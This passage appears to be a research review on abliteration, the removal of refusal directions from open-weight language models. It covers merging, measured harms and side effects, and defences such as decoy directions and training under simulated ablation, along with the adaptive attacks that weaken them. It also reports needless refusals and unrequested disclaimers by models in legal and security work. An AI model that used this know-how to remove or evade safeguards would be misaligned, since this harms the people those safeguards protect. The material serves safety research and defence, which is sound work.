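The algebra covers only the weights, so it doesn't imply that an edit at half strength removes half the refusals or does half the damage. The best measurements come from *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which merged three original models with public abliterated versions of them. The differences between the originals and the abliterated versions had an effective rank of almost exactly 1, as the formula for the plain edit predicts. The table shows the share of 400 harmful requests to which each weighted average gave a harmful answer, counting an answer as harmful only if two judge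 models agreed.

| Share of edited model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 17.7% | 50.7% |
| 40% | 33.3% | 24.5% | 55.2% |
| 60% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 59.0% |
| 80% | 60.0% | 37.2% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 61.0% | 55.0% | 64.0% |

Harmful answers become more common at every step, but not in proportion to the share. At 80 percent, Qwen shows almost the full effect of the edit, while Llama shows only about half.

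Ma and colleagues also tried three other merging methods. One, task arithmetic, starts from the original model and adds a multiple of Δ. With a single edited model, this is the same formula as the weighted average, so the differences of up to 2.6 points between their results give a rough idea of the measurement noise. The other two methods discard some of the changes before merging. The results of all four methods, including the weighted average, were within 3.5 points of each other, so the choice of method made little difference here.

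The study can't show that merging restores lost ability, because the edit barely lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K. Qwen scored 80 percent before the edit and 79 percent after the researchers removed the main refusal direction at full strength. Merges with a 20 or 60 percent share of the edited model also scored 80 percent. A useful test would need a model like Yi-1.5-9B, whose maths performance fell sharply after Heretic's edit, but nobody seems to have published measurements of such a merge.

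### Merges that add something new

The algebra changes if the edited model has had further training. Healing adds another change H, so the weights are W + Δ + H, and averaging them with the original gives

W + tΔ + tH

The last term contains some of what the model learned during healing, which no weaker edit could supply. The average may therefore perform better or worse than a weaker edit, depending on what the training added.

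Averaging an edited model with its original could also bring back refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that models made less safe by fine-tuning recovered much of their safety when merged with their originals, and still did well on the tasks they had been trained for. Merging a healed abliterated model with its original weakens both the edit and the training that followed it.

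A merge can also include a model with a different specialism. If someone has fine-tuned the original for maths, giving weights W + F, averaging that model with the abliterated one produces

W + (1 − t) F + tΔ

An equal average contains half of the maths training and half of the edit. Other methods add both changes in full, giving W + F + Δ, and F may then restore some of what the edit removed. With the plain edit at full strength, W + Δ writes nothing along r, so anything the merged layer writes along r comes from F.

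For many fine-tunes this contribution may be small. Ma and colleagues measured how much of a model's change lay within the few directions that refusal removal had altered most. This share was about 99 percent for the abliterated models, but only about 0.1 percent for fine-tunes in maths, programming, medicine, finance and law. But a small overlap doesn't guarantee a small effect on refusals. One model whose refusals had been removed by fine-tuning also had an overlap of 0.1 percent, yet gave harmful answers to 63 percent of the requests.

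Ma and colleagues merged only one modified model at a time with an original. They didn't combine an abliterated model with a maths fine-tune, the merge that might compensate for damaged arithmetic. A test of that merge would need the same control as healing, since adding the maths fine-tune to an unedited model could raise its score just as much.

Changes to weights add up exactly, but their effects on behaviour don't, so testing changes separately may not predict what happens when they are combined. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved groups of weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training. Moving more of the safety-trained weights sometimes made the model refuse less.

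A merge can also affect a model's abilities and safety differently. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges of two instruction-tuned models with their base versions. As the base model's share rose, the merged models became less safe on a test of toxic language, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. These models weren't abliterated, and a knowledge test might miss the arithmetic errors that abliteration can cause.

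### Averaging changes row lengths

Averaging also has a different effect on norm-preserving edits, which restore each row of a matrix to its original length. Even if two rows have the same length, their average is shorter unless they point the same way. If θ is the angle between the original row w and the edited one, the merged row has the length

|w| √(1 − 2t(1 − t)(1 − cos θ))

In the earlier example of norm preservation, the edit turned the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), all of length 1. Averaging each original row equally with its edited version gives (0.9, −0.3) and (−0.4, 0.8), with lengths of about 0.95 and 0.89. A norm-preserving edit at half strength would have kept both lengths at 1, and its rows would point in slightly different directions. Merging is therefore not the same as a weaker edit here, and it loses the row lengths that the method was designed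 to preserve.

The loss may be tiny in practice. If the edit turns a row by 5 degrees, averaging the original and edited rows equally gives a row about 0.1 percent shorter.

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, is a merging method that avoids this shrinkage by rotating one vector towards the other instead of moving in a straight line. *OpenMarkX* (2025), a paper on watermarking, notes that SLERP keeps the vector's length constant and suggests that this may preserve what the models have learned more faithfully. Which length stays constant depends on what is rotated. In the example, rotating each row separately keeps both lengths at 1, while rotating the whole matrix as one long vector preserves only the total length and leaves the rows with lengths of about 1.03 and 0.97.

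*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) defines another version of SLERP, which interpolates between the changes that two models have undergone since their common starting point. This version can't merge an edited model with the unedited model it started from, because the unedited model's change is zero and so has no direction.

Nobody seems to have tested whether SLERP helps abliterated models. The experiments on recovering safety after fine-tuning included SLERP, but linear averaging consistently gave the best balance between safety and performance.

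## What changes in an edited model that standard benchmarks miss?

Standard benchmarks such as GSM8K consist of questions that the original model did not refuse. Comparing scores before and after an edit can show whether the model got worse at those questions, but not how well it handles requests it used to refuse. Most benchmarks also mark answers only as right or wrong. They don't measure changes in the model's political slant, how often it adds unwanted warnings, or its judgement when no answer is clearly right. Needless refusals seldom affect the scores either, so benchmarks can miss the main benefit of an edit as well as some of its drawbacks.

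### Willingness and ability

A model that refuses a task fails it, even if it could have done it well. Removing the refusals makes it possible to tell unwillingness from inability. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Willing but Unable* with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models. They gave each model 70 safe programs and asked it to introduce SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker interfere with a program's database. Developers need many examples of such flaws to train software that detects them, and reliable examples are scarce.

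Twenty of the programs were web applications and the other 50 were short snippets. Three automatic scanners checked the results, and two of the researchers inspected every program that a scanner flagged. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model and programs | Refused, original | Succeeded, original | Refused, edited | Succeeded, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, web applications | 0.0% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% |
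| 3B, snippets | 6.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B, web applications | 73.3% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| 7B, snippets | 4.7% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B, web applications | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| 14B, snippets | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

The largest model refused every request before the edit and succeeded on most of them afterwards, so its original score of zero didn't measure its ability. The smallest model rarely refused before the edit, which made no clear difference to its results. When it failed, it often copied the safe program and only added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code. Carleo and colleagues conclude that abliteration can only unlock abilities that a model already has.

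The results support this conclusion for one kind of flaw and one family of models. It is less clear whether the edit also damaged the models. In all three rows where the original seldom refused, success was lower after the edit, by 2.0 to 6.7 points, though each difference on its own could be due to chance. The original 14B model never attempted the task, so nobody knows whether an undamaged but willing version would have done better than the edited one.

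At least 93 percent of the edited models' answers contained valid code, but the researchers had no tests to check that the rewritten programs still worked. The edits also changed the models' predictions considerably, with a KL divergence between 1.39 and 1.57. This is almost as high as Heretic's worst result in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, though the two studies may have measured it differently.

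If removing refusals only unlocks existing ability, it should matter more in more capable models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They define the safety gap as how much a model's dangerous capabilities differ with and without its safeguards. In their tests of biochemical and cyber capabilities, the gap widened as models got larger.

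The Qwen2.5-Coder results follow the same pattern. The gap was 88 to 97 points for the 14B model and slightly negative for the 3B model. Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards with several techniques, so their result concerns safeguard removal in general, not only abliteration.

### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to measure how much ability a model loses on the requests it used to refuse. Grading dangerous instructions requires expertise, and the original model refused these requests, so it provides no answers for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They then bypassed the refusals and checked whether the answers were still correct.

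They created the refusals in three ways. They gave the model a standing instruction not to answer questions on a topic, such as maths or biology. They fine-tuned it on examples of refusals. They also reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drugs, which triggered the model's existing safety training. Because unusual wording might itself cause mistakes, they wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

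The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (B − J) / B

Here B is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the attack. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 percent of the GSM8K problems. Nikolić and colleagues measured a tax of 91 percent for one attack on this model, which would lower its accuracy to about 8 percent.

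The highest tax in the study, 92 percent, came from attacks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt until the target model complies. Attacks that overcame refusals about equally often could have very different taxes, and the tax wasn't generally lower for larger models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was tested with its existing safety training, accuracy fell by up to 26 percent.

None of the eight attacks edited a refusal direction, so the 92 percent figure doesn't apply to abliteration. The rewriting attacks put the question in a new and often distracting context, which probably explains much of the capability loss they cause. An abliterated model receives the question as the user wrote it, so any loss must come from the change to its weights.

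Fine-tuning, the attack most similar to abliteration, also changes the weights and largely preserved accuracy. But unlike abliteration, it trained the model on correct answers from the same subject, which may have made up for some of the damage.

The Qwen2.5-Coder 7B results allow a rough estimate of the tax for abliteration. On the snippets, the original model succeeded in 94.0 percent of all cases and refused 4.7 percent, so it succeeded in about 98.6 percent of the cases it didn't refuse. The edited model succeeded in 89.3 percent, which gives a tax of about 9 percent.

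On the web applications, the original model succeeded in about 81 percent of the cases it didn't refuse and the edited model in 90 percent, so the tax is negative. The two estimates may disagree partly because the programs the original agreed to rewrite weren't typical of the rest. A better test would follow the design of Nikolić and colleagues by training a model to refuse maths problems, abliterating it, and comparing its answers with those it gave before that training. Even then, artificial refusals might be easier to remove cleanly than those from a developer's safety training.

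### Needless refusals and disclaimers

Courts have to process descriptions of violence and abuse, which a model may mistake for harmful requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four unedited models on 1,652 paragraphs from judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8 percent of them in English, and 69.0 percent when the prompt added that the request came from the supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none with or without this addition. Removing refusals would therefore help some models much more than others.

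*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) measured the effect of abliteration on translating and summarising sensitive legal documents. Refusals fell from 6.8 percent to zero, but the share of answers with a disclaimer, such as an unrequested warning about the content, fell only from 7.9 to 5.1 percent.

Abliteration removed the refusals but left most of the disclaimers. A court can't use a translation with an added warning until someone removes the warning, but the translation would still count as a success if only refusals were measured. Some unedited models in the study never refused but added disclaimers to more than a quarter of their answers. The edited Gemma model that Lai described also kept its disclaimers.

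Models also needlessly refuse some security work. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, tested three small Qwen2.5 models on 30 defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code and analysing security patches. They also gave each model ten misuse requests to see whether making it more helpful with legitimate work made it comply with those too.

They removed the refusal direction from the activations while the model ran, and did not test permanent edits to the weights. The table compares this removal with other changes, using scores averaged over the three models. Security scores range from 0 to 1.

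| Change to the model | Security score | Security tasks refused | Misuse requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 17% | 10% |
| Prompt describes the work as authorised | 0.47 | 11% | 7% |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 10% |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 9% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 13% |

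Removing the refusal direction raised the security score by only 0.04, but it more than quadrupled the number of misuse requests that the models answered, from 3 to 14 out of 30 (ten requests to each of three models). A response counted as unsafe if it wasn't a refusal and contained procedural language, so these answers weren't necessarily useful to an attacker.

The small gain in the security score isn't surprising, because the original models refused only 17 percent of the tasks. If a refused task scores zero, the tasks they attempted averaged about 0.46 / 0.83 = 0.55. Attempting another 6 percent of the tasks with the same average score would add about 0.03, which is close to the observed gain. Most of the low scores therefore reflected limited ability.

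Even this gain is uncertain. In a pilot with fewer prompts, removing the same kind of direction lowered the security score of all three models by 0.08 to 0.12. Removing a random direction reduced refusals of security tasks just as much, so the drop may have had little to do with the refusal direction. The clearest effect specific to removing the refusal direction was on the misuse requests.

Fine-tuning worked far better, but it taught the models how to do the tasks as well as making them willing to do them. For a security team with small models like these, teaching the tasks would probably be more useful than removing refusals. The study can't show whether the same is true of larger models, which may be able to do more of the tasks they refuse.

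### Political slant

Some people choose an abliterated version of a Chinese model because they expect it to be free of political censorship. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested this with questions about the status of Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, so she or he has a stake in the subject. The study compares the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and NVIDIA's American model Nemotron 3.5 Bolt with abliterated versions that other people had published.

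Ko showed each model pairs of opposing statements and measured how likely it was to answer "yes" to each. One statement agreed with the position of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and the other with that of the People's Republic. The score is the first probability minus the second, so it ranges from −1 to +1, and a positive score favours Taiwan's position. Ko asked the questions in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified ones used in mainland China. The table gives the average score over 16 pairs on sovereignty.

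| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

Switching only between simplified and traditional characters moved Bolt's score by 0.53, and the gap was almost as large after the edit. Qwen's gap grew slightly, from 0.29 to 0.35. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no gap, so the models weren't simply worse at reading simplified Chinese. Ko suggests that the characters indicate which body of text a statement probably came from. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, text about Taiwan in simplified characters used the mainland government's terms 3.7 times as often as text in traditional characters.

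Abliteration affected the two models' political answers in different ways, although it isn't designed to remove associations of this kind and adds no new information about Taiwan.

Bolt mainly became more likely to answer "yes". When Ko asked in traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is a country, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.22 to 0.51. For one question about whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, it rose from 0.42 to 0.60. Someone who asked only one of these questions could conclude that the edit had shifted the model towards one side. Subtracting one probability from the other avoids this mistake. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.7 to 0.8 for one statement and from 0.2 to 0.3 for its opposite, the difference remains 0.5.

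Qwen's position shifted after abliteration, mostly because it agreed less often with the mainland government's statements. It used the phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close equivalent, in 115 of 243 answers, down from 166, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of at least 0.77 in all three forms of the question. The original refused in 23 of 27 answers about 1989. The abliterated version never refused, but it sometimes used the Chinese government's names for the events as if they were neutral.

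The edit may not have caused the whole shift in Qwen. Ko used heavily compressed versions of the models, and the abliterated Qwen stored 89 of its 144 changed matrices more precisely than the original did, which could have affected some answers. Rewording the statements to call the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and give the People's Republic its full name raised the models' scores by 0.10 to 0.33, which is comparable to the effect of the edit on Qwen.

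A four-sentence system prompt describing Taiwan as a sovereign state had a much larger effect than the edit, raising the abliterated Qwen's score to at least +0.93 in each case. Because the prompt supplied the answers that score highly, this result shows how readily the model follows instructions, not that it had become neutral. Ko notes that a prompt asserting the opposite would presumably work as well.

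### Decisions on a task without refusals

An edit can also change a model's behaviour on a task it never refused. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked models to predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, using reports and debates from 18 weeks. The study compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, neither of which ever refused, with abliterated versions from a single publisher. Each model made five predictions per share per week, for a total of 21,600 across the four models.

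The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95 percent confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The edited and original models saw the same information, and the edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain the difference.

The extra optimism didn't improve the predictions. The abliterated Gemma's choices did better than the original's when the market rose and worse when it fell, as expected from a model that predicts rises more often. An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed this added optimism. Both Qwen versions followed the formatting instructions equally well, and the abliterated Gemma's only notable decline was in how often it gave a specific event or price that would change its prediction.

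The models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 and write a sentence arguing against their own decision. Both edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty in these sentences, but the average confidence rating rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Fafuła argues that if the edit had only released the models from restraint, both would have become more confident. This argument rests on a small effect, since Gemma's average barely moved, although the share of its ratings at or below 0.60 grew from 16 to 30 percent.

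Fafuła also argues that the optimism must be a side effect, since there were no refusals to remove. The component that the edit removes from harmless requests might carry caution as well as refusal. But safety training can make a model cautious about financial predictions without making it refuse them, so the optimism could come from removing part of what that training taught. The study didn't examine the models' activations, and its results fit either explanation.

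Fafuła suggests that the models may have become more positive or agreeable in general, not only about finance, and Bolt's greater readiness to say "yes" would fit this. The study used only one task, one language and one role for the model, so testing the idea would require other kinds of decisions. The publisher also hasn't fully disclosed how it made the edits, and another method of abliteration might have different effects.

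Anyone comparing a downloaded edited model with its original also has to check that nothing else differs. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded those results and repeated all 5,400 predictions with the correct template. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed in different ways and found that the edited one expressed less doubt and gave fewer low confidence ratings. But when the models were uncompressed, the edited Gemma gave more low ratings than the original.

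## Are newer or specially defended models harder to edit cleanly?

Weidmann, who developed Heretic and Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), wrote when introducing ARA that standard abliteration usually works easily on older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation (quoted in Young). One possible reason is that newer safety training spreads refusal over more directions, so removing one achieves less. Architectural changes might also weaken the edit by accident, or later layers might compensate more for what the edit removes.

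### Older and newer releases compared

Young tested the claim on five pairs of models. Four pairs match an older and a newer model from the same family, each with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth compares Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3.5-4B. Young applied the same edits to both models in each pair, under the same limit on KL divergence. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages the plain edit, MPOA and the four-direction SOM method, plus one other method for the smallest pair.

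| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

None of the four larger pairs fits Young's prediction that the newer model would keep more refusals after every method. Weidmann's claim fits the OLMo pair best, because the direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer model than in the older one, while ARA left slightly fewer. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA lost more of its effectiveness than the direction-based edits did.

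Some of the newer models also refused more before editing. Subtracting that initial difference reduces the direction-based figure from 10.7 to −2.4 points for the larger Qwen pair and from 17.3 to 0.9 points for the smaller one. The figure remains about 36 points for OLMo. The newer Qwen models therefore seem to have started with more refusals rather than lost fewer of them to editing.

Subtracting refusal rates can mislead, though, when the original models refuse at different rates. If an edit cuts one model's refusals from 90 to 45 percent and another's from 70 to 35 percent, both lose half their refusals, but subtraction makes the first look 10 points less resistant. Young therefore also calculated the share of prompts refused by each original model that the edited model still refused. After direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 points higher for the newer OLMo model than for the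 older one. No other pair showed a difference that clearly exceeded chance.

### Why only the OLMo increase is robust

The figures for the larger models come from one search per method, and a repeated search can give a very different result. Averaging three methods reduces some of this variation. Young's estimate of the variation between runs gives a margin of error of about 15 points for the larger pairs' direction-based averages and about 26 for the ARA figures, which compare only two runs. By this standard, the direction-based increases for OLMo and the small Qwen pair differ from zero, as do the ARA results for the larger Qwen pair and Gemma, though Gemma's barely does.

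These margins assume that runs vary equally at every refusal rate. If they vary less near 0 and 100 percent, the typical variation of one run is instead

σ = 0.83 × p(1 − p)

where p is the refusal rate as a fraction. This gives about 21 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 3 at p = 0.04. Qwen3.8-27B still refused 40 percent of prompts after ARA, so its result becomes much less certain. Of the four differences above, only the OLMo increase is distinguishable from zero under both assumptions, and even that would become uncertain if the true variation were at the high end of Young's estimate.

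The OLMo increase also held up when Young used a second judge model, at 32.3 points instead of 36.9. This check matters because the main judge and both OLMo models come from the same developer. By contrast, Gemma's small direction-based increase came entirely from 200 malicious-code prompts that Young had compiled. The newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on those prompts, but 6.8 points lower on the four public prompt sets.

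### What else changed between releases

The OLMo result is good evidence that direction-based edits worked less well on that newer model, but not that newer safety training was the cause. The models in each pair came out 9 to 23 months apart, and their developers changed many things besides the safety training. The newer Qwen models replace some attention layers with a more efficient kind, and the newer model in the small Qwen pair also has fewer parameters than the older one. Gemma grew from 46 layers to 60, while Mistral Small shrank from 56 to 40. Three quarters of Olmo-3.1's layers attend only to a limited stretch of recent text.

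Young could partly test one architectural explanation for the difference between the two OLMo models. Both normalise each layer's output, which weakens direction-based edits, and the corrected version of MPOA allows for this. The correction reduced the difference only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so normalisation explains little of it. An experiment that Young cites, on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, suggests a more promising explanation. More varied openings to that model's refusals spread the refusal signal over more directions and weakened edits that remove only one. Young didn't measure whether this had happened in Olmo-3.1.

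Young also cites a study of 24 open models in which susceptibility to abliteration didn't depend on model size. The best predictors were the safety training method and the architecture, which changed together in Young's pairs.

### When resistance reflects a weak test

A model can also seem resistant because the tester's edit was poor. Four of the eight published models that Young checked refused less than the study's own best edited models, with little loss of capability. One of the four was a version of Olmo-3.1-32B, the model that had seemed to resist direction-based edits.

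Young's refusal rates therefore give an upper bound on the rate that would remain after a better edit. To show that a model resists abliteration, a tester has to try strong attacks and see them fail, but a single good edit can refute the claim. Public edited models are easy to check because they already exist. But they can't show whether newer models are harder to edit, because nobody knows how much effort went into each edit.

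Young's capability tests also don't show that newer models lose more capability from the edit. The two models with the largest average losses were Gemma-4-31B, a newer release, and OLMo-2-32B, an older one.

### Spreading refusal across the answer

Developers can also prepare a model before release so that abliteration either fails or damages it more. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models to give longer refusals, which describe the topic neutrally, then decline the request and explain the ethical reason. Ordinary refusals are short and often open with the same few words, and the researchers suspected that this concentrates the refusal signal in one direction that is easy to find. The training data contained 4,289 harmful prompts with the longer refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions.

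The table shows how often the models refused 550 harmful questions after abliteration, with and without this training, and how their scores on the knowledge test MMLU changed.

| Model | Refused after edit, ordinary | Refused after edit, defended | MMLU, original | MMLU, defended | MMLU, defended then edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
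| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The defence lowered MMLU by about one point, made the models 10 to 18 percent worse at predicting ordinary web text, as measured by perplexity, and made their refusals longer. Editing the defended models lowered MMLU by another 4.6 points for Llama and 5.2 for the smallest Qwen, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 points for the undefended versions. The edit still left most refusals in place on these two defended models. The third defended model lost only half a point when edited, so the defence doesn't reliably make editing more damaging.

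The refusal rates may overstate how well the defence works. The judge model classified answers as safe or unsafe, so it could count an answer as a refusal if the edited model gave the neutral description and then stopped, or if it wrote nonsense. The edited Llama gave incoherent answers 11 percent of the time. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested only edits that remove a single direction, the kind they designed their training to defeat.

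### Training under simulated ablation

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, instead trained models to refuse while the refusal direction was missing. During training, their program removes the direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests and rewards the model for refusing anyway. The model must then learn to recognise harmful requests by other signs. In simplified form, training minimises

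−p log P(refusal | h − R) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | h) − log P(helpful answer | h′)

Here h is the activations on a harmful request, R is their refusal component, and h′ is the activations on a harmless request. The program removes R with probability p. The last term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. Because training changes the activations, the program recalculates the refusal direction every few steps.

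After training with simulated ablation, the rate of harmful answers with the refusal direction ablated fell from 53.3 to 10.4 percent for Llama 3 8B, from 85.6 to 21.1 percent for Mistral 7B and from 92.8 to 18.8 percent for Gemma 7B. Training on the same refusals without the simulation left the rate at 44 to 70 percent, so the simulation accounts for much of the benefit. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points, and scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational quality, fell by 0.07 to 0.26.

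The ablation in these tests set the refusal component to its average on harmless prompts, as Marshall and colleagues recommend. Yu and colleagues explain that setting it to zero had significantly worsened performance in small early experiments. This supports the view that zero can be the wrong value in transformers too.

### Decoy directions

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) try to mislead anyone looking for the refusal mechanism, without changing the mechanism itself. They rewrite a few neurons that contribute little to the model so that harmful requests trigger a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. The difference in means then points mostly along this decoy.

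Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 5 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 50 along a perpendicular one. The attacker's estimated direction is then (5, 50) scaled to length 1, or about (0.10, 0.995), which is almost perpendicular to refusal. Removing it from a layer output of (5, 0) leaves (4.95, −0.50), so the output keeps 99 percent of its refusal component. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal when the decoy is strong enough. The proof is only about directions, so tests are needed to show whether the model still refuses.

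They compared their method with six trained defences on Llama 3 8B. The table shows their results for the decoys and for the method of Yu and colleagues. The first two columns give the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answered, and the third gives the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered when not under attack. The repair in the last row is a further edit to reduce needless refusals.

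| Defence | Standard ablation | Automated attack | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% | 68.1 | 7.89 |
| Simulated ablation | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% | 67.2 | 7.37 |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% | 66.8 | 7.38 |
| Decoys with repair | 1.0% | 22.3% | 99.2% | 66.8 | 7.56 |

The decoys lowered the MMLU score by 1.3 points and the MT-Bench score by about half a point. On five other models, these scores barely fell, although one model answered 6 percentage points fewer harmless requests. One run of the method takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for the trained defences. A developer has to apply the decoys before the first release, because the method assumes that attackers have no copy of the undefended model.

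The two studies differ widely on how much simulated ablation makes a model refuse harmless requests. Yu and colleagues reported that their Llama model answered 97.6 percent of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, while Muhamed and colleagues measured 60.4 percent. Yu and colleagues tested 100 such requests after including 150 others from the same collection in the training data, which may have made the test easier. The studies also used different judge models, and Muhamed and colleagues tested the publicly released model, which may differ from the one in the original experiments.

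### Attacks that a defence was not designed for

The same table shows that simulated ablation nearly stopped the attack it had been trained against but had almost no effect on the automated one. Another trained defence failed in much the same way. Young cites a similar result for defences designed to stop harmful fine-tuning. With these defences on Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration still succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent without a defence.

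Muhamed and colleagues attacked defended models with a method that adapts to each model, and every defence they tested this way weakened. The models with the four strongest defences eventually gave harmful answers to between 58 and 75 percent of requests (65 percent for the model with decoys). But the attack also damaged the models. By the last round, the model trained under simulated ablation had fallen from 7.37 to 4.01 on MT-Bench, and the model with decoys scored 5.82. These defences may therefore make a clean edit harder even when they can't prevent the removal of refusals. It is uncertain how much of the damage is due to the defences, because repeated edits could also damage an undefended model.

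A low rate of harmful answers can have causes other than a good defence. One of the six trained defences allowed no harmful answers under the automated attack, but the attack had degraded the model's text. Another model answered only 20.8 percent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests before any attack, so it looked safe partly because it refused so many requests.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, criticise earlier tests of defences for treating evasive, incoherent or off-topic answers as safe. This criticism is sound and would apply to the results for longer refusals. They also write that nobody had tested a defence against abliteration on more than five models or compared it with more than four others. That doesn't fit the study by Muhamed and colleagues, which covers six model families in its main tests and compares six other defences on one of them.

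Their own defence, INSEP, trains a model so that its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while it still refuses the harmful ones. They measure the separation as

(m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²)

where m₁ and s₁ are the average and spread for harmful requests along that direction, and m₀ and s₀ are those for harmless ones. With averages of 6 and 1 and spreads of 2 and 1, the separation is 25 / 5 = 5. If training brings the averages to 3 and 2, it falls to 0.2, and a difference in means carries little information about refusal. Brugere and colleagues report that INSEP came first among seven defences on a combined score averaged over eight models. They designed both the defence and the score, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

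### What a sound audit should report

Young proposes a minimum standard for testing whether an open-weight model resists abliteration. Combined with the checks that Brugere and colleagues apply to defences, it suggests that an audit should report:

- the refusal rate of the unedited model, since a higher starting rate can look like resistance;
- results for at least one direction-based method and one like ARA, because one can fail where the other succeeds, as happened on Gemma-4-31B;
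- at least two searches per method with different seeds and, for a trained defence, several training runs as well;
- results under more than one limit on KL divergence, because on the search prompts a different limit reversed the comparison between ARA and the direction-based methods in three of the four larger pairs;
- refusals on new prompts from several sources, scored by at least two judge models;
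- capability, coherence, needless refusals and divergence over whole answers, measured before and after the attack.

People should also check some of the judges' labels. Young suggests 100 answers per pair of models on which the judges disagree, and 50 on which they agree, in case they share the same mistake. If one of the labels being checked is wrong in about 10 percent of the disagreements, a sample of 100 estimates that rate with a margin of error of

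1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.06

or 6 percentage points. Young's own study had no such check. A second seed for the larger models would have been affordable, since nearly all the searches on them together took about 18 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the tests of the edited models.

Even an audit that met this standard would not cover fine-tuning, which Young, Muhamed and colleagues, and Brugere and colleagues all left out of their tests. Young also turned off the models' reasoning and generated one answer per prompt by always taking the most probable next token. Refusal rates could differ when a model reasons before answering or when its answers vary at random, as they do in many chat applications.
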